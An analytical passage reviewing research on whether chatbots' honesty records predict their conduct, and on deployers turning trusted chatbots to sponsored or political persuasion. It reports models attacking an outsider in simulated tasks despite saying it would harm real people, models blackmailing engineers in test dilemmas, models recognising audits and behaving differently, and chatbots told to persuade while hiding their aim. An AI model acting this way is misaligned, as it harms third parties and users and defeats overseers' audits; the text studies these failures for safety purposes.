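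Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation to test whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They stopped the model just before it acted and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

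With about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. But when it simply continued working, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The other six models in this comparison came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Five of them also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models.

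Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably because its training favoured finishing tasks. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

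This looks more like situational honesty than the behavior of a strategic adviser, because a model trying to appear safe would have little reason to state, when asked, that its next step would hurt someone. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The inconsistency is worrying under either explanation, because a record of sound answers would not have predicted the attack.

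The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. But in GPT-5.5's written reasoning, the main reason for not attacking was practical obstacles, rather than the attack being harmful or outside the task. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted attacks in 7% and 32% of runs.

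This resembles Bostrom's second scenario. Limited ability seems to explain much of the weaker model's clean record, so there is no need to assume that it was waiting for a better chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real system. Greater ability also doesn't always make conduct worse, since Anthropic's later models attempted attacks in at most 1% of runs.

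These experiments measured actions in cybersecurity tasks rather than false statements to users, so the percentages are not direct evidence of how often a persuasive chatbot would lie.

### How far honesty training carries over

Whether a record reflects general or situational honesty depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues compared several training methods on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Their main tests covered a broader range of misconduct than lying, putting the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer.

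Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best in a broader audit, even though giving advice is quite different from acting alone. A separate experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on fictional stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

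So good conduct can carry over to very different situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) is less encouraging overall. Lindsey, who works on the inner mechanisms of models at Anthropic, writes there that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over well to new situations and others didn't, and one of the failures reached a released product. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude,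 which should concern companies that sell a model under their own brand name.

Two studies provide some more direct evidence about deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained on, in longer conversations and on larger models. Anthropic adds that the team did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The customer-service study likewise found that training for honesty reduced lying when models had an incentive to lie, though this was tested on only a few openly available models.

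An auditor should therefore ask how a model got its good score. If the developer trained it on questions like those in the audit, the score is equally consistent with situational honesty and general honesty. If the developer trained it on something quite different and it still scored well, general honesty becomes more likely.

### Audits that a model can recognise

Recent models more often show signs of recognizing tests. A good result may then show only how a model behaves when it expects to be observed, which is when general and strategic honesty look alike. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models did better because they were better aligned or because they suspected a test.

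OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Awareness of being tested therefore doesn't always make a model look better. What a model thinks a test is for may affect its behaviour as much as knowing that it is a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even when their percentages didn't match those from real use.

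A dishonest model that recognises only some tests is also likely to be caught if there are enough of them. Suppose a strategic model tells the truth whenever it recognises a test and lies half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, it lies in 5% of them, like the careless liars in the earlier example, and has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. If it recognises 99%, the chance rises to 0.995^100 ≈ 61%. These figures hold only if the model recognises each test independently. If all 100 share a giveaway, such as the same artificial wording, a model that recognises one may recognise them all, and adding more tests would then barely improve the chance of catching it.

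Newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies, so they may recognize a test that seemed realistic to an earlier generation. OpenAI concludes that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. This supports Bostrom's conclusion without assuming that any model has hostile aims.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More fact-checking of the same kind would not help much, since all three sources of honesty would produce the same result. Unannounced audits would help more, because a strategic model can't behave well only when it is being audited if it doesn't know when that is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. Simulated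 tools can still reveal that a conversation is a test, but a chatbot that only talks needs no tools, so persuasion should be one of the easier things to audit this way.

The audits would also have to cover unfamiliar subjects and situations in which a lie pays. An example with invented numbers shows why one kind of test isn't enough. Suppose that after reading a model's record, an observer thinks there is a 60% chance of general honesty, 30% of situational honesty and 10% of strategic honesty. The model then passes an announced audit on unfamiliar subjects. A generally honest model would certainly have passed, a situationally honest one would have had an even chance, and a strategic one would have passed because it knew about the audit. The probabilities become

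general 71%, situational 18%, strategic 12%

The observer should now be slightly more suspicious of a strategy than before, because the test ruled out only its rival. Next, the model passes an unannounced audit in which lying would have paid well. Suppose a situationally honest model again had an even chance of passing, but a strategic one had only a 20% chance. The probabilities are now

general 86%, situational 11%, strategic 3%

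Auditors can learn more by varying the stakes. They could repeat one customer-service case with $10, $1,000 and $100,000 at risk for the company, and separately vary how easily the customer could check the answer. If the model lied more often when the company had more to gain, and less often when the customer was more likely to catch the lie, that would suggest the lies were strategic. If its lying depended instead on the field or the wording, situational honesty would be the better explanation. However, very high stakes are hard to simulate convincingly, and it would be reckless to give real ones to a system whose honesty is in doubt.

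Studying a model's internal workings could help when its behaviour doesn't reveal its motives. In a small pilot, the customer-service researchers looked inside two models for a signal that a customer's claim was valid. They used 16 short scenarios, with prompts that called for either an honest or a deceptive answer. The signal was similar under both prompts when the models read the customer's question, but lower under the deceptive prompt by the time they began to answer. In one model, the signal had also distinguished valid claims from invalid ones before the answer began. The researchers caution that the signal is not a direct measure of belief or intent.

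Researchers will probably need such methods more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders are beginning to get the access this work requires. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave the models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

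## When the company behind a trusted chatbot changes its purpose

A chatbot's deployer may earn users' trust with years of accurate answers and then use that trust to sell recommendations or back a political party. This can happen without anyone tampering with the system or the chatbot saying anything false.

### What auditors check and what users trust

Auditors check one configuration of a chatbot, but users mostly trust its name. Few people who open ChatGPT could say which model is answering them or what instructions it has, and OpenAI has replaced the model many times since 2022. If another company bought the service, users would still open the same app. In the conspiracy experiments, talking to a single chatbot also raised people's trust in generative AI as a whole, so an accurate chatbot may lead people to trust products that no auditor has examined.

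Trust can survive a change in funding too. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. In a 26 March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", though it didn't publish the metrics. If the ads haven't changed the answers, as OpenAI promises, users had no reason to trust the answers less. But steady trust doesn't show that the answers stayed the same, because users might not have noticed a subtle change.

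Evidence about a deployer's purpose also gets weaker with age. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a deployer uses its chatbot only to inform people, and that there is a 5% chance each year of a lasting change of purpose. After *n* years without new evidence about the purpose, the observer's confidence should be

0.99 × 0.95^*n*

The figure falls from 94% after one year to 77% after five and 59% after ten. Further accuracy audits won't slow this decline if the deployer would keep every claim accurate after changing its purpose. Meanwhile, users may trust the chatbot more each year.

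### A health agency and a sunscreen maker

In a hypothetical case, a public health agency runs a chatbot that corrects false beliefs about sunscreen, such as the idea that it causes more skin cancer than it prevents. Fact-checkers rate 99% of its claims true, and doctors send patients to it. Then the agency loses part of its budget, and a sunscreen maker offers to pay for the service. The agency uses the system prompt to instruct the model to favour the sponsor's lotion when people ask what to buy, but to make only accurate claims.

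A parent asks which sunscreen is best for a child. The chatbot replies that the sponsor's lotion has a protection factor of 50, filters both main types of ultraviolet light and passed an independent laboratory test. It adds that some people find the supermarket's own brand greasy. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the supermarket's lotion has the same protection factor, passed the same test and costs a third as much.

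The next audit again finds that 99% of the claims are true. The chatbot also still does its old job well, because a sunscreen maker is happy for it to refute rumours about sunscreen. Auditors who repeated the original tests would find nothing wrong.

The harm to this parent is a few pounds, and the public may be better off if the service would otherwise have closed. A sponsor selling supplements to people who need medical treatment could do much more damage with the same line in the prompt. In both cases the sponsor is paying for the agency's reputation, because the same recommendation from an unknown chatbot would be worth less.

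### Steering people towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer a purchase. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

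After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. People who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
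| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference in either format. The large effect came from instructing the model to persuade, and it didn't differ significantly between the five models.

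The models rarely made things up, and did so only 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing their rivals. But they hedged or added warnings about rival books 55 points more often than about sponsored books, and gave rivals a flat, perfunctory description 42 points more often. These two patterns were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, though this doesn't prove that they caused the choice, because the models determined when to use them. The sunscreen chatbot's remark about greasiness is the same technique. Because the models also embellished the merits of sponsored books, the experiment doesn't show how well a strictly accurate chatbot would have done.

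Participants could then exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Learning which books the chatbot had been promoting lowered that share by only about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction, but many participants may not have cared much which book they had picked, since most preferred the dollar. People would probably resist more when choosing a mortgage. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real advertiser could promote the ones that suited each reader.

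If the same rates applied to the health agency, the effect would be large. Suppose that 200,000 people a year ask its chatbot which sunscreen to buy. Compared with a chatbot that merely listed the sponsor's lotion first, one that tried to persuade people would win the sponsor about

200,000 × (0.612 − 0.268) ≈ 69,000

extra customers. A chatbot that also hid its aim would win about 28,000. If each of them paid £8 more than necessary, the annual cost to the public would be about £550,000 or £220,000. An accuracy audit would record none of it.

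### Labels and warnings

Labels did little in the book experiment, even though participants also got a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books. The 5.7-point difference between the groups with and without labels was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may have helped somewhat. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart.

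*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that flatter their users. In its experiment with 2,610 people, a notice that the system was an AI did not measurably change how they saw it. Explicit warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reduce its influence.

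A more specific disclosure did work. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

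Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 among people who had seen the instructions. The AI label probably had little effect because at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

The book buyers also knew that the chatbot was promoting something, so a general statement of purpose may not be enough. Perhaps people need to know which conclusion the chatbot will push and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say which mattered. The two experiments also used very different tasks. People may get used to such notices and stop reading them.

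Such a notice depends on the deployer being honest about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Under such a rule, the health agency would have to tell users about its new instruction the day it added it.

Users can also defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had a reason to recommend sponsored products and found that one short request from the user removed the effect of that incentive in every model. The study says this remedy doesn't cover harmful sponsored products. A parent who asked the health agency's chatbot for a table of prices, protection factors and test results would see that the supermarket's lotion was just as good, but people who trust the agency have the least reason to ask for one.

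### Advertising in chat assistants in late 2026

ChatGPT is the largest test of whether a company can sell advertising in a chatbot without letting advertisers influence its answers. It reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). By October 2026, ChatGPT ran ads in 89 countries and OpenAI had reported advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*.

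Adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the ads, which are labeled and usually appear below an answer. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. By default, the model can't see the ad. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its ads are more like the neutral listings in the book experiment, which hardly changed what people chose, than like the chatbot that tried to persuade them.

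Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of the market, reports that Google places ads above and below its AI Overviews and, in some countries, inside them. Perplexity, an AI search company, says that advertisers can't pay to appear in its product listings. Microsoft has carried ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023, while Google had repeatedly denied wanting them in its Gemini chatbot, according to a February 2026 Straits Times article, *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*.

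OpenAI has quickly loosened its rules on health advertising. In February it said that ads could not appear near topics like "health, mental health or politics", but by October it had narrowed "health" to "personal health". OpenAI prohibited all healthcare ads when it announced its plans in January, but in November an advertising agency owned by WebMD began placing them for hospitals, as AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* reports. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow approved American advertisers to promote dietary supplements, medical tests and disease awareness campaigns, among other things. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, had already counted four rule changes between March and August.

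OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand the programme as its safeguards improved, so the expansion didn't break a promise. But someone who read the rules in February and hasn't checked since would now be wrong about them. The promise of independent answers, which OpenAI said "will always remain true", still stands.

Sponsored Agents are a new test of the separation between ads and answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced a trial in which people who click an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reported that eligible businesses outside the United States could also create these agents by late November. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't make a sponsor's agent impartial,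 and an accuracy audit of ChatGPT wouldn't cover the agent. Yet users reach it through a product they already trust. In an interview, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI advertising executive said the company wanted to make ads "very native" to the experience. As ads become more native, users will find it harder to distinguish a sponsor's agent from ChatGPT.

### Political uses

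A company could also use a trusted assistant for political persuasion. The closest public example is Grok, where changes to its instructions in 2025 showed that a general assistant can suddenly start pushing a political claim. xAI blamed some of those changes on an employee, so they don't show a company deliberately exploiting its users' trust.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. This is a good reason to doubt that a new campaign chatbot would swing an election, but it is less reassuring about a chatbot that millions of people already consult. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The chatbot figure includes what the campaign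 pays to reach people, whereas a company with a popular assistant has already reached its users.

The chatbot would still have to wait for users to raise the subject, or risk being as conspicuous as Grok. The effects might also be small, as they were in the American election experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found larger effects, but on policies they had chosen because people's views on them were easy to change.

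OpenAI doesn't accept ads for or against candidates, parties or policies. It also refuses all government ads, including public service announcements, so a health agency couldn't buy an ad about sunscreen. An approved company could still run a disease awareness campaign. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also bar customers from using its models for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference. These rules constrain advertisers and customers, but OpenAI can change them, as it did with health ads.

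### What the law and company policies would catch

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, one of two provisions in the Act that bear on persuasive chatbots, has required since 2 August 2026 that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. It would not affect the health agency, whose chatbot never pretended to be human, and the British experiment suggests that such a notice wouldn't weaken the chatbot's influence.

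Article 5 has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. For the ban to apply, an AI system must meet all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
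4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article doesn't require a false statement, so a chatbot that misled people with true ones could in principle violate it. But overpaying for sunscreen is hardly significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The ban is more likely to apply to a chatbot that steered sick people away from treatment.

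Older consumer law fits the sunscreen case better. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader commits a misleading omission if it hides the commercial intent of what it is doing and this is likely to change what people buy, even if each of its claims is accurate. A health agency that sells recommendations would probably count as a trader, but someone would have to discover the payment before the directive could be enforced.

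A hidden political purpose would escape the law more easily than a commercial one, because consumer law is about purchases. EU Regulation 2024/900 requires advertisers to label political ads and name the sponsor, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't govern AI chatbots. They suggest it as a model for rules that would.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe dangers. It said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as its limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its own framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale.

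Neither approach would detect a new purpose. A capability test measures what a model could do if someone told it to manipulate people, and the health agency's model is equally capable before and after its new instruction. Such tests can still help a developer decide how widely to release a model.

Only one of these company policies, OpenAI's promise of independent answers, would directly forbid what the health agency did. The promise applies only to ChatGPT, so it wouldn't bind an agency that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes turning the promise into a law that bans paid influence over chatbots' answers and requires regular independent audits of AI advertising systems.

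### Would anyone notice?

A company with a trusted chatbot has a lot to lose, and rivals and journalists have good reasons to expose a change in its purpose. If they would notice the change quickly, fear of exposure might be enough to deter the company.

During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, ran a commercial in which an AI adviser inserted an ad for a dating site into its answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "clearly dishonest", since OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers. The commercial reminded a huge audience of that promise, which probably made breaking it more damaging for OpenAI. But Anthropic hadn't found ChatGPT putting ads in its answers, and a rival gains from raising the suspicion whether or not it is true.

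In November 2026 a trade publication noticed a much smaller change. OpenAI's help page on shopping had said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were neither ads "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". The current version, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, says only that the results are not ads. Search Engine Roundtable soon covered the edit in *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships*. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* gave what it called the cynical reading, that OpenAI was making room for partners to influence recommendations.

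The new wording doesn't show that anyone is paying for better placement, and OpenAI still lists the same kinds of information as the basis for its choices. The episode supports the claim that people would notice a change, but only one in a public document. Nobody could tell from the help page whether the recommendations had changed, and if OpenAI had left the old sentence in place, readers would have had no change to notice.

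Users are a weak safeguard because most don't notice the bias. In the book experiment, 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it also hid its aim. Calculations from the other published figures suggest that about 10–12% reported bias even when the system had only put sponsored books first, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. A company or regulator counting complaints would therefore find it hard to distinguish covert persuasion from the usual level of suspicion. The content of the complaints would be more useful. When the chatbot hid its aim, the people who noticed bias identified the promoted books with 68% accuracy, so thousands of complaints about the same product would be a strong clue.

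To work as a deterrent, exposure must also harm the company. Participants who saw the campaign chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, though they weren't noticeably angrier. Most book buyers who had kept their book still kept it after learning how the chatbot had steered them. If real users react as mildly, the threat of exposure will deter only companies that expect regulators or business customers to react more strongly.

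OpenAI moved into advertising despite the risk to its reputation. The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising* recalls that Altman once described a ChatGPT that told people what to buy as dystopian. The same article reports that roughly 95% of users are on the free plan, which explains the pressure to find another source of income. But OpenAI announced the change, labeled the ads and offered ways to avoid them, as one would expect of a company protecting its reputation. A smaller deployer that gets less public attention, or one about to close or be sold, has less reason to take such care.

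Outsiders could look for a hidden purpose without access to the company's contracts. In the book experiment, chatbots with no instruction to persuade described sponsored and other books in almost the same style. When told to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. When also told to hide their aim, they still wrote 29 more. An auditor could ask the health agency's chatbot about every leading sunscreen each month and compare the descriptions' length, caveats and omissions. If one brand suddenly began to get longer descriptions and fewer warnings, the auditor would have reason to ask whether someone was paying for the change.
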